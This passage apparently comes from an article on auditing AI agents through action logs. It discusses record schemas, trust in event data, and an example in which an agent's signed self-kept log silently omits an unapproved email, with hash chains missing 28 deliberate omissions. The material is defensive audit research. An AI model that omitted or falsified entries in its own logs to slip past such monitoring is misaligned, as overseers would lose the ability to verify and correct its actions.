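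The two fields for the system's state could also reduce the dependence on keywords. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) proposes defining an action by its goal, its output, the change it causes and its preconditions, rather than by the tool's name. Under this definition, a call that lowers the customer's balance is a payment even if the tool is called `update_reservation_baggages`.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a record with eight fields. The record includes human approval, the origin of the data the agent used, the versions of the agent's code and tools, and which other agent requested the action. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces differ between models and raise privacy concerns.

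Neither proposal has a field for whether an email reveals too much, so even a complete record would help little with the cases in R-Judge.

### Whether the record is complete and true

A monitor is only as reliable as the event history it reads, as researchers on business processes have long recognised. *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (2019) cites trustworthiness, the assumption that recorded data is correct and accurate, as a basic property of event data. It handles doubtful entries by calculating the best and worst conformance scores a case could have. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (2020) notes that the usual techniques assume precise timestamps, although real logs often leave the order of events unclear.

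Another problem with agents is that their own software often writes the only log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email in which its agent sends an attachment to an outsider. The agent's log has valid signatures and lists three such emails from the agent's account. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four, so the agent's log is missing one.

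The signatures show that the three entries are authentic, but they can't show that no entry is missing. Zhao and colleagues prove the point by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent three approved emails. In the second, it also sent a fourth without approval and didn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both, so an auditor who reads only that log can never confirm the firm's claim. The gateway's list shows the difference. (In the example the auditor still can't blame the agent, because a person might have used the same account.)

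Nian and colleagues rank log protection from weakest to strongest: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. Higher ranks protect better against changes to existing entries but don't help when an event was never logged. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries in the log an agent's software kept of its own activity. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

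Refuting the firm's claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. The auditor can refute it with one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't cover that email. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record of every email, taken from a source that the agent can't bypass, and an approval for each one.

An approval also has to cover the action the agent took. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window and the agent sends a document to a journalist. The firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to issue an approval naming the recipient and the exact attachment, and the server has no such approval. The click shows only that someone using the account confirmed something. The approvals in τ-bench are also chat messages, so a monitor would have to match each "yes" with the details the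 agent had just listed. The approval number in the twelve-field record is useful only if it leads to an approval that names account B and €900.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The first of these duties applies from 2 December 2027. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. They suggest that a component outside the agent's control, such as a payment or mail gateway, keep a second record of every important action. With that record and a matching approval, an auditor could establish that someone approved a transfer of €900 to account B, but not whether that person had read the account number.
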